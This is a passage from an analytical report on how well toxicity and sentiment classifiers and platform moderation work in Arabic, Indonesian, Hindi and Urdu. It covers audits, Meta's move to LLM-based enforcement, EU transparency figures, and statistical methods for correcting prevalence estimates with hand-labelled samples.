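The scores run from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). mDistilBERT gave "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" a score of −0.98 in English and +0.53 in Bengali. On average, mDistilBERT rated Bengali slightly more positively than English, while IndicBERT rated Bengali more negatively, so the direction of the error depends on the classifier as well as the language. Comparing averages also misses most of the error, because mDistilBERT's averages for the two languages differ by only 0.066 even though it reversed the sentiment in more than a quarter of the English–Bengali pairs.

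Training data seems to matter at least as much as model size. Lia and Dipta suggest that mDistilBERT does badly because it is a compressed model. But Tabularis, a compressed model of the same family that was trained on synthetic examples in many languages, reversed less than a third as many pairs as mDistilBERT.

The last column compares the literary form of Bengali with the everyday one. All four classifiers were less consistent on the literary form, probably because it is rare online. Lia and Dipta do not say whether the two groups of sentences have the same content, so topic may explain some of the difference.

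No one labelled the sentences by hand, so a reversal shows that at least one label is wrong or that the translation is poor, but it doesn't show which. The measure also favours cautious classifiers, since one that labelled every sentence neutral would have no reversals. The audit is strong evidence that sentiment labels can change with the language of a text, but it gives no error rate for Hindi or Urdu, or for toxicity.

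### What the labelled examples contain

Translated training examples can teach a model a good deal about toxicity in another language. In a public competition run by Jigsaw, all the labelled training comments were in English, and participants translated them. Lees and colleagues trained their model on such translations, and it reached an AUC of 0.937 on comments in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish.

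Translated American comments lack insults that English speakers don't use, such as *cocot* or an Indian slur for journalists, so a model trained on them will tend to miss local abuse. *HateDay* found a correlation between classifier performance and familiar targets, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The way developers choose labelled examples can also cause false alarms. For example, developers who search for abuse might collect training data in which 60% of the comments that mention a religious group are toxic, when only 5% are on the real platform. The model will then give an otherwise neutral comment that mentions the group a score of about 0.6 instead of 0.05. If the comment also contains a word that is twice as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, the correct score is still below 0.1, but the model's odds double from 1.5 to 3 and its score rises to 0.75, above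 a threshold of 0.7.

An experiment on English comments shows that training affects this kind of error. Lees and colleagues cite results for two versions of a small BERT-type model. The first, trained in the usual way, classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the identity group where it did worst. The second, trained to do as well as possible on its worst group, raised that figure to 70.0%, while overall accuracy fell to 89.9%. Developers could try the same method on Hindi comments about Muslims or Indonesian comments about Christians if they have enough labelled examples of such comments.

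### Who the raters are

A model trained on raters' votes learns those raters' standards. For example, if 80% of raters in one country and 30% in another consider a teasing remark toxic, and four fifths of the raters come from the first country, the model learns a score of 0.70, which is far too high for readers in the second. The raters' background can raise or lower scores in a language, depending on who the raters are and which remarks they disagree about.

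In the study of everyday situations described earlier, answers from any two countries matched on at most 55% of the questions about emotion, though agreement on toxicity may be quite different. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that raters' demographics and beliefs affect how they label toxicity in borderline cases.

Disagreement within a country complicates such comparisons. When three Brazilian volunteers judged which of two toxicity scores suited a comment better, their agreement on a random sample was only 0.18, not far above chance. With few raters per country, personal differences could easily be mistaken for national ones. To isolate the effect of the raters' country on a classifier, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same comments, with labels from a different country each time.

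### Translating before scoring

The Brazilian volunteers took part in Kobellarz and Silva's (2022) study of translation, *Should We Translate?*. The researchers took about 96,000 Portuguese comments on news about Brazil's 2018 election, translated them into English with Microsoft's software, and scored both versions with Perspective. The English scores were much lower overall, and the drop was largest for the comments that scored highest in Portuguese.

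A statistical effect like the one that inflated the correlation for German tweets explains part of that second finding, but not why the scores as a whole moved towards zero. Perspective also used separate models for the two languages at the time, so the drop combines the effect of translation with any difference between the models' scales.

In some of the examples, insults were lost in translation. One commenter wrote "LU-LA-DRÃO", a pun on the name of the politician Lula and *ladrão*, "thief". The translation software left the pun and several disguised insults untranslated, and the comment's score fell from 0.68 to 0.24. The study may understate such losses, because the researchers corrected spelling and removed comments with fewer than half their words in a dictionary.

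The volunteers did not know which score belonged to which version. They preferred the Portuguese score in 58% of choices on the random sample, but in only 53%, barely above chance, on comments where the two scores differed most. The evidence therefore only weakly supports Kobellarz and Silva's recommendation to score the original.

Translation makes more sense when no good classifier exists for the original language. Kobellarz and Silva cite research in which translating text into English and using the best English tool worked better for sentiment than tools made for the original language. Perspective can score Urdu only after translation. Comparing those scores with scores for untranslated text can mislead. If translation softens the Urdu comments while the Hindi ones are scored directly, Urdu speakers will look more polite than they are.

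### Why Perspective's own causes remain unknown

Suppose Perspective gives "Jaga cocotmu!" a score of 0.1. The model may have been trained on too little Javanese, Jigsaw's labelled data may have contained no examples of *cocot*, or the raters may have thought the word was harmless. Any of these would produce the same score. An outsider can learn that *cocot* is the problem by changing the comment, but would have to retrain the model to learn which cause is responsible.

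Explaining the tool's biases requires the training data and labels, which Jigsaw has not released. Jigsaw also has not documented who the raters were. Hartmann and colleagues therefore call the biases "measurable but not explicable". The repeated German scores could come from the step that converts the model's raw output rather than from the model itself.

Jigsaw's comparison of models comes closest to an experiment on the causes. All the models learned from the same labelled comments, so differences between them must come from something else. In Arabic, the in-house mBERT had an AUC of 0.762, while the small version of mT5, which Google pretrained on public web text, had 0.896. Perspective's new model, which reads bytes, had 0.908. Reading bytes can't be the main reason for the improvement, because mT5 achieved most of it while splitting text into tokens, as mBERT does. The in-house mBERT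 got its vocabulary and pretraining only from Jigsaw's comments, which probably included too little Arabic.

This explains the weakness of a model that Jigsaw did not launch in Arabic. The model it did launch still scores 0.07 lower in Arabic than in English. That gap could come from fewer labelled examples, poor translations, inconsistent raters or harder comments.

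## What is observed on platforms that moderate these languages

A platform that moderates a language badly can remove harmless posts or penalise the people who wrote them (wrongful removal), and it can leave abuse online (missed abuse). *Think Outside the Data* (2025), on moderation in languages with little training data, describes both harms in languages of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Raising the classifier score required to remove a post reduces wrongful removals but leaves more abuse online, so a platform with a poor classifier can't solve both problems by adjusting this threshold.

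The classifier is only one part of the moderation system. Users report posts, human reviewers judge some of them, and both reviewers and software apply the company's rules. Among the four languages, the most detailed public account of how these parts work together is for Arabic.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In September 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. The request arose from a case about an Al Jazeera post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy BSR, which published its review in September 2022. BSR examined moderation in May 2021, when protests over evictions in East Jerusalem escalated into Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza, using internal data, individual removals and interviews.

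BSR found that Meta wrongly removed Arabic posts and penalised their authors, more so per user than in Hebrew. Meta also left up Arabic posts that praised Hamas or incited violence against Israelis. In Hebrew, the bigger problem was failure to remove abuse, though Meta also wrongly removed some Israeli posts.

Part of the difference came from the software. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it proactively detected suspected violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the violence.

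A language with a classifier can have more wrongful removals per user than a language without one, even if the classifier is as accurate as user reports. Suppose a classifier and user reports together lead to 200 removals per 1,000 users in one language, while reports alone lead to 50 per 1,000 in another. If a tenth of removals are mistakes in both languages, the first has 20 wrongful removals per 1,000 users and the second has 5. BSR's per-user comparison is therefore good evidence that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes, but weak evidence that Meta was wrong about a larger share of the Arabic posts it removed.

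BSR also had no figures for how common violating posts were in each language in Israel and Palestine. If Arabic posts broke the rules more often, Meta would have removed more of them even with perfect moderation. BSR published no error rates, because the internal data did not meet its standards for formal disclosure.

It did conclude that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers who may not have understood it. If a reviewer removes a post after mistaking a Palestinian expression for a threat, a classifier trained on that decision can repeat the mistake on thousands of posts. The problem is smaller for Hebrew, which is more standardised and whose reviewers are likely to know the local context.

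The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on the worst days, and Meta's staff told BSR that they had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them. A classifier that performs acceptably in an ordinary month may therefore do the most harm in a crisis, when few people are free to correct its mistakes.

BSR found no evidence that Meta discriminated on purpose, and attributed the unequal effects to policies and practices that looked neutral. In a joint statement posted by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights groups welcomed the review but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate" actions to censor Palestinians.

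### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out ten of them and parts of four more, and to study the feasibility of another six. It declined the remaining one, which Lawfare reports was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should shape platforms' rules.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. The most relevant change is a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to moderators likely to understand it. This addresses one of the causes BSR suspected, and better human decisions could also improve the labels used to train future classifiers. Meta expects fewer errors but has not published error rates by dialect from before and after the change.

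Meta decided not to track how much hate speech targets each protected group, citing limited resources. Without those figures, nobody can tell from its overall prevalence numbers whether it misses more hate against Muslims or against Jews. Meta also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for penalties, though it says it already gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases.

### Maghrebi Arabic

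Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in North Africa, has about 100 million speakers (Internet Society Foundation, *Content Moderation in the Global South*, 2025). *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) presents a study of how these dialects are moderated, which the foundation funded and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, carried out. According to a summary by CDT's research director (Thakur, *New CDT research report*), the study found that automated moderation is less accurate because training data for these dialects is poor and the teams that build language software lack diversity.

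Users have adapted to what they see as political censorship by disguising words, a practice known as algospeak. Many also join large groups to report posts, because ordinary reports achieve little.

Deliberate misspelling and mass reporting both make moderation harder to measure. A Tunisian who misspells a political word may avoid a wrongful removal, but somebody else can hide a slur in the same way. If such misspellings become common, a platform could record fewer removals of both political posts and abuse without getting better at telling them apart. Mass reporting can draw attention to abuse that a classifier missed, but an organised group can also use it against a harmless post.

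CDT (2025) later compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, using interviews with social media users, digital rights advocates and others. Interviews are useful for learning how people experience moderation and change their behaviour, but they can't show how often a platform makes mistakes. Tamil is the only South Asian language in the comparison, so the study provides no direct evidence on Hindi or Urdu.

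### Hateful tweets after five months

Missed abuse is easier to count. In February 2023, Tonneau and colleagues checked which of their hand-labelled tweets from September 2022 were still online.

| Sample | Hateful tweets gone | Accounts suspended, among those with a hateful tweet | Accounts suspended, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 17 of 76 (22%) | 12% | 27% |
| Indonesian | 9 of 37 (24%) | 17% | 5% |
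| English | 15 of 58 (26%) | 12% | 11% |
| India, in English | 32 of 167 (19%) | 12% | 3% |
| All eight languages | 144 of 706 (20%) | 8% | 8% |

A tweet counts as gone if Twitter suspended the account or if someone deleted the tweet. Some users may have deleted their own tweets, so the first column may overstate how many Twitter removed. Account suspensions removed 13% of the hateful Arabic tweets and 16% of the hateful Indonesian ones.

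These figures provide no evidence that Twitter removed hateful tweets less often in Arabic or Indonesian than in English, but the samples are too small to rule out a difference. The true share of hateful tweets no longer online could be from about 15% to 33% in Arabic and 13% to 40% in Indonesian. Roughly three quarters of the hateful English tweets also stayed up, even though English is the platform's best-resourced language.

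Hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate estimate, tweets with scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and tweets with adult content were 17 points more likely. In Arabic, 59% of the tweets with adult content had disappeared, so Twitter was able to act on Arabic content, although links and images probably make pornography easier to recognise than hate.

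Severity made no detectable difference to whether hateful tweets stayed online. All 19 violent hateful tweets in the Indian sample and all 6 in the Arabic sample were still online. Tonneau and colleagues also cite leaked documents according to which Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021, so Twitter was probably not unusual in leaving most of it up.

In the Arabic data, Twitter suspended 27% of the accounts whose sampled tweets were not hateful, but only 12% of those with a hateful tweet. The most likely explanation is a purge of spam accounts, whose tweets often look harmless one at a time. But if 5% of those 7,080 suspensions were mistakes, Twitter wrongly suspended about 350 accounts in the sample while most of the hateful tweets stayed up. The audit can't show how many were mistakes, because Twitter may have acted on tweets that nobody labelled.

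All of this describes Twitter around the time of its sale to Elon Musk in late 2022. The removal rates may be different on X today.

### Moderators per language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish information about their moderation, and their reports include the number of moderators for various languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al.) divides these numbers by the amount of content in each language. It estimates the amount of content from all tweets posted on one September day for X, and from about 26,000 randomly chosen videos for YouTube.

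Relative to the amount of content, YouTube had on average 55% as many moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as for English, and X had 7.5% as many. For Arabic alone, the figure on X was 7%, according to The Media Leader. However, YouTube had more moderators per video for most EU languages than for English.

The gap between Arabic and English moderation on X may be smaller than it looks. DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) reports that all 2,294 of X's moderators were proficient in English, while 81 spoke German, 52 French and 41 Portuguese. The English total therefore probably includes people who spend their time on other languages. If only half of them worked on English posts, Arabic's share would double to about 14% of the English level, which would still be a wide gap.

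X's reports give no staff number for Indonesian, so its staffing can't be compared with its share of tweets. Indonesian accounted for 2.9% of original tweets on the day of the sample, about four times German's 0.7%. X may well employ Indonesian speakers and leave them out of the reports, which exist to inform the EU about languages used there, but outsiders can't check.

The study supports earlier claims by Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021, that platforms invest too little in moderation outside English. But the number of moderators measures effort and is weak evidence of how often they are right. Ten people who know Moroccan Arabic may do better on Moroccan posts than fifty who know only the Egyptian dialect, though a platform would count both groups as Arabic speakers.

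### Error rates in European reports

The same law requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a new standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the overall figures for five platforms, which each platform calculated itself.

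| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is again a poor measure of moderation software when violations are rare. Facebook's software has an accuracy of 100% although it missed nearly half of the violations, and YouTube's has an accuracy of 98.9% although it missed almost all of them.

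X seems to have by far the best software in the table, but it probably tested it on a very different mix of posts. If the three measures have their usual definitions and describe the same posts, they determine what share of those posts broke the rules:

*share* = (1 − *accuracy*) / (1 − *sensitivity* + *sensitivity* × (1 − *precision*) / *precision*).

The calculated share of posts that broke the rules is about 1% for YouTube, 75% for X and 96% for TikTok. No ordinary feed consists mostly of violations, so X and TikTok may have tested their software largely on posts they had already flagged. Such a test overstates sensitivity because it leaves out abuse that nobody noticed. It also overstates precision, since only about 63% of X's flags would be correct at the same error rates on a feed where 1% of posts broke the rules.

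Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 95%. These figures cannot all come from the same set of posts, because that precision and sensitivity would put accuracy at 89% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries.

None of these figures is specific to Indonesian, Arabic, Urdu or Hindi. The law requires a breakdown only for the 24 official languages of EU member states, which do not include these four. Compliance is poor even for the official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 and X covered seven, while TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead. On those three platforms, an Arabic comment posted in Germany would count towards the figure for Germany.

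Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million for the second half of 2025. But platforms don't have to state a post's language, and an earlier study by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found that none of the eight large platforms it examined did. Researchers therefore can't use the database to count removals in Arabic or Urdu, even within the EU.

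### The move to large language models

These figures describe systems that Meta is now replacing. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for much of its content enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) says the new tools are built on large language models. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that such models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

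It is harder to tell how far other platforms have adopted language models. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions in the EU database as fully automated, but that label could refer to a language model, an older classifier or a list of banned words.

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. The change matters most for smaller languages, since Indonesian, Arabic, Hindi and Urdu are so widely spoken that they were probably already among the 80. BSR's review confirms this for Arabic. The 98% is a share of people, who often speak more than one language, so an Indonesian who writes comments in Javanese may count as covered because the system handles Indonesian.

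Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports test results for three kinds of violation. The new AI systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%, and found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the tests concerns hate speech or insults, and Meta gives no results by language.

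An overall improvement can hide a decline in one language. If Urdu made up 5% of the test cases and its error rate rose from 10% to 15%, while the rate for the other languages fell from 5% to 1%, the overall error rate would still fall by about two thirds. Meta says it deploys a system only once the system consistently outperforms current methods in all its tests, which compare the system's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. That is a sound rule if Urdu is tested separately, with reviewers who know the language well, but Meta doesn't say whether it is.

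The civil society group APC, in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), criticises Meta for cutting 8,000 jobs in May 2026, some of them in the teams that deal with hate speech and incitement. It argues that weaker safeguards put people in the Global South at particular risk, because online abuse there has led to persecution offline. The argument is plausible, but APC bases it on past failures, including the rise in hate on X after Musk cut its safety staff, and doesn't measure how the new system performs in Hindi or Urdu.

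Meta had already answered part of this criticism in its announcement, which said that people would continue to write the rules, test the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also says that it can increase its AI capacity in any language as needed, and that the systems adapt to local slang and code words. If this works, the extra capacity would help in a crisis like that of May 2021, when the company couldn't find enough reviewers, but it would also spread mistakes faster if the model misclassified posts in the local dialect.

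Before introducing the new systems, Meta had focused its automatic searches on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. This change may affect the four languages unequally. Meta now probably relies more on users' reports to find ordinary insults in Hindi or Indonesian, and would therefore miss more abuse. Its automatic searches still target Arabic posts about armed groups, and BSR found that many of the wrongful removals were made under the policy that covers such groups.

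Independent evidence on the new system is not yet available. The Oversight Board says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) that it has had early, confidential access to the system and will use what it learned in a report for the whole industry. It sees a chance of better moderation in low-resource languages, but warns that language models can be biased, invent facts and misread sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Board has also asked the public for research on low-resource languages.

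Until that report appears, the closest public evidence comes from tests of other models. In these tests, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged many random tweets, and labels changed when models translated Urdu posts into English. Those models followed researchers' instructions. Meta can give its own system detailed rules and information about the conversation, so its error rates could be much lower.

### Rules, reviewers and software

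Even a clearly wrong removal may not come from the classifier. During the 2021 crisis, Instagram and Facebook search hid posts with #AlAqsa, a hashtag that mostly referred to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites. BSR traced the error to a worker in Meta's outsourced operations, so a better Arabic classifier would not have prevented it. The worker had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and put the hashtag on a list of blocked terms.

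Other removals result from the platform's rules. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned praise of listed groups, even for their work as a government. Hamas governed Gaza, so a Palestinian who praised it for repairing a road could break the rule, while an Israeli could praise their own government for the same thing. BSR points out that legal lists of terrorist organisations focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Even a classifier that applied such a policy perfectly would remove more political speech in Arabic than in Hebrew.

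Public records rarely show whether a person or a program made a decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries for the EU but marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU's database of moderation decisions. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it had made them almost instantly.

Appeals are an unreliable guide to how often platforms make mistakes. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. In one language, 30% of the affected users appeal, but in the other, where the explanations are poorly translated, only 5% do. The platform will reverse up to 300 removals in the first language and 50 in the second, so it will appear to treat speakers of the second language better. Users who don't appeal also keep their penalties. BSR found that in 2021, wrongful removals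 left users with strikes that made their other posts less visible and stayed in place unless the users appealed.

Collections of removed posts have a similar limitation. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) analyses Arabic posts, mostly supporting the Palestinian side, that Facebook removed during the conflict on the grounds that they broke its community standards. Arabic speakers can judge whether those removals were right, but to work out what share of all Arabic posts Facebook wrongly removed, they would also need to know how many posts it left up and how it found the ones it removed.

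The platforms' classifiers are private and separate from Perspective, so Jigsaw's AUC for Arabic is no evidence of how well Meta's classifier works. BSR's doubts about how Meta's classifier handles Palestinian Arabic also don't prove that Perspective has the same weakness. Both systems learned from human decisions, so their errors could have a common cause, but they had different raters, rules and training texts. A researcher who finds that Perspective scores Palestinian comments too high therefore can't conclude that Facebook removes too many of them.

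## Correcting estimates with hand-labelled samples

If researchers know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity in a language, they can work back from the share of comments it flags to the share that are toxic. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical tests:

*true prevalence* = (*apparent prevalence* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1).

In the first case for language B, the classifier flags 7.25% of comments, and the formula gives 0.0225 / 0.45 = 5%. This is the same as in language A, so the correction removes the false gap between the languages. In the second case, the classifier flags 4.9%, and the formula gives 0.039 / 0.39 = 10%, which reveals a real gap.

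### When the correction breaks down

The denominator is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags toxic and harmless comments at the same rate. At 0 the formula fails because the flags contain no information about the true share, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. Even when the denominator is well above 0, small mistakes in the error rates cause large mistakes in the corrected share. The table shows the corrected share in B, where 5% of comments are toxic, if the researcher uses slightly wrong error rates.

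| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.95 (correct) | 5.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 4.1% |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 7.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.92 | −1.8% |

An error of one point in specificity distorts the corrected estimate more here than an error of ten points in sensitivity, because 19 out of 20 comments are harmless. Impossible results like the one in the last row do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures for that dataset were negative.

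A corrected share also needs a realistic margin of error. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, and several alternatives treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. Fiedler (2026) uses a simple solution, the bootstrap, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The researcher redraws both the hand-labelled sample and the larger collection at random many times, repeats the correction each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

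### Error rates from another language or platform

Error rates measured in English can produce wrong estimates when applied to other languages. In the second case for B, using A's error rates would give a corrected share of 3.7%, when the true share is 10%. B looked one percentage point less toxic than A before the correction and looks 1.3 points less toxic after it, so the borrowed rates make a wrong conclusion worse.

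Fiedler found the same problem in tests where one AI model graded the exam answers of two others. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. Using the same grader error rates for both models could make the worse one appear better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

Error rates also differ between platforms. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, used Perspective to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) found a similar difference between political and other forums on Reddit when it used a classifier to identify political comments, and corrected for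 it by calibrating the two groups separately. But it did not calibrate the Perspective scores behind the claim about toxicity in its title.

Using a hand-labelled sample to correct figures for later months requires an assumption about what has stayed the same since. The Rogan and Gladen formula assumes that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. The alternative is to assume that a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic as before. Wu and Resnick had people label about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, then applied both kinds of assumption to every week of 2022. By the end of that year, whether Twitter appeared more or less toxic than Reddit depended on the assumption used.

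The choice of assumption matters most when the classifier is weak. In one simulation where the true share rose from 20% to 60%, the wrong assumption gave an estimate of 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. A second hand-labelled sample from the end of the period can show which assumption held.

Wu and Resnick also noticed that Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores in May 2022. They still had their labelled comments, so they could rescore them and calibrate the new version. Rescoring will be impossible once Perspective closes, so anyone who may want to correct its scores later will need to have saved the texts and their scores before then, though people can label the texts at any time.

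### How many comments to label

To estimate a proportion *p* to within *d*, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases. For a sensitivity near 0.5 and a margin of 10 points, *n* is 96, and all 96 have to be toxic. If 0.3% of posts are toxic, which is about the share of hateful tweets that *HateDay* found in Indonesian, a random sample would need some 32,000 posts to contain that many. At 100 posts an hour, each labeller would spend 320 hours on it. Estimating a specificity near 0.95 to within one point takes about 1,800 harmless posts, which are easy to find.

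It is better to label a sample from every band of scores than to label only the flagged comments. Labelling only flagged comments takes less work, but it measures precision without showing how many toxic comments the classifier missed. The sample should include a larger share of the high-scoring comments, with each comment's chance of selection recorded. The table gives an invented example with 100,000 comments.

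| Score | Comments | Labelled | Found toxic | Estimated toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 90,000 | 1,000 (1 in 90) | 2 | 180 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 8,000 | 800 (1 in 10) | 40 | 400 |
| Above 0.7 | 2,000 | 500 (1 in 4) | 200 | 800 |

Each labelled comment is weighted by the number of comments it represents, which is 90 in the lowest band, 10 in the middle band and 4 in the top band. The weighted estimate is 1,380 toxic comments, or 1.4% of the total. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier catches 800 of them, so its sensitivity is 58%. Without the weights, a researcher would report that 10.5% of comments are toxic and that the sensitivity is 83%.

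The 2,300 labels give about the same precision for the toxic share as 6,000 labels from a simple random sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band. If the labellers had found five toxic comments there instead of two, the estimated sensitivity would drop to 48%. Using nearly all the labels on high-scoring comments is therefore a mistake. Neyman allocation gives each band labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Here that would put about 1,370 of the 2,300 labels in the lowest band.

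### Who should label, and what to do about disagreement

One labeller per comment is too few when toxicity is rare. If 0.3% of comments are toxic and a labeller wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones, the measured share will be about 1.3%, more than four times the true share. If three labellers make such mistakes independently, a majority will wrongly mark only 0.03% of harmless comments. Three labellers are therefore a sensible minimum, and Wu and Resnick used five.

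More votes don't help when the labellers share a misunderstanding. Three Egyptians may all misread the same Moroccan expression. There seems to be little research on how to spread labellers across regions, but the evidence on dialects suggests some rules:

- **Arabic:** sort the comments by dialect and give each group to people from that region.
- **Indonesian:** include speakers of Javanese and Sundanese, whose insults often appear in Indonesian comments.
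- **Urdu:** choose people who read it in both Urdu script and Latin letters, from India as well as Pakistan if the comments come from both.
- **Hindi:** choose people who are used to reading both Devanagari and Hinglish.

If different panels label different dialects, some comments should go to two panels to show whether one is stricter. Labellers also shouldn't see the classifier's label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the machine's answer on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

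Researchers should keep the comments that labellers disagree on. They can label each one by majority vote, use the share of "toxic" votes as the label, or ask an expert to decide. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) suggests sending the expert a large share of the disagreements and a smaller random share of the agreements, because two labellers can make the same mistake.

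They tested this on 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, measuring how much less often logged-in users make personal attacks. When they corrected with the majority label of two annotator panels, they underestimated the link by about a quarter, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. When they used the additional decisions in place of an expert's, the average error was below 1%. The "true" labels came from another panel of crowd workers, so the test shows that the method can recover a chosen standard but doesn't establish whether that standard is right.

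Chew and Williams recommend labelling 10 to 20% of the collection and sending 10 to 25% of those texts to the expert. This would be wasteful for a collection of a million comments, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels and hardly at all on the percentage of the collection they cover.

### Correcting a regression

A corrected percentage is enough for comparing two languages, but not for studying how toxicity depends on language, topic and anonymity together. For this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a maximum-likelihood adjustment. When toxicity is the outcome, it works as follows:

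1. The researcher specifies a main model, which gives the probability that a comment is toxic from its language, topic and other features.
2. An error model gives the probability that the classifier flags a comment, depending on whether it is toxic and on its language.
3. For each hand-labelled comment, the software multiplies the probability of its label by the probability of the classifier's verdict given that label.
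4. For every other comment, the software adds up the two possibilities. A flagged comment in B is either toxic and rightly flagged (0.05 × 0.50) or harmless and wrongly flagged (0.95 × 0.05), which makes 0.0725 in total.
5. The software adjusts both models together until the observed data are as probable as possible.

If toxicity is a predictor instead, the method needs a third model to estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic given the other predictors.

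TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared this adjustment with three other methods in their simulations. GMM calibration predicts the true label from the classifier's output and combines the result with an estimate from the hand labels. Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels many times and averages the results. The pseudo-likelihood method uses only summary error rates, such as precision.

| Method | Random error in a predictor | Differential error in a predictor | Random error in the outcome | Systematic error in the outcome |
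|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood adjustment | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Multiple imputation | Works | Works, but less precisely | Biased | Biased |
| GMM calibration | Works | Biased | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Biased | Biased | Biased | Biased |

In the paper's simulation, multiple imputation was not suitable for random error in the outcome, although the paper's overview lists it as suitable. Only the maximum-likelihood adjustment works in the last column, which is the relevant one for comparing toxicity between languages, but it was much more precise than the hand labels alone only in the larger simulated datasets. It also relies on a correct error model and on labellers who make no mistakes. If the classifier's errors depend on both language and topic, the error model has to include both.

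Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, avoids the need for a correct error model. Researchers train a model on the hand-labelled comments to predict the human label from the machine's score and other features. They predict each comment's label with a version of the model that did not learn from that comment. If *g* is the prediction, *y* the human label and *π* the comment's known chance of selection for labelling, the comment gets the value

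*g* + (*y* − *g*) / *π*

if it has a human label, and *g* if it does not. The researchers then use these values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

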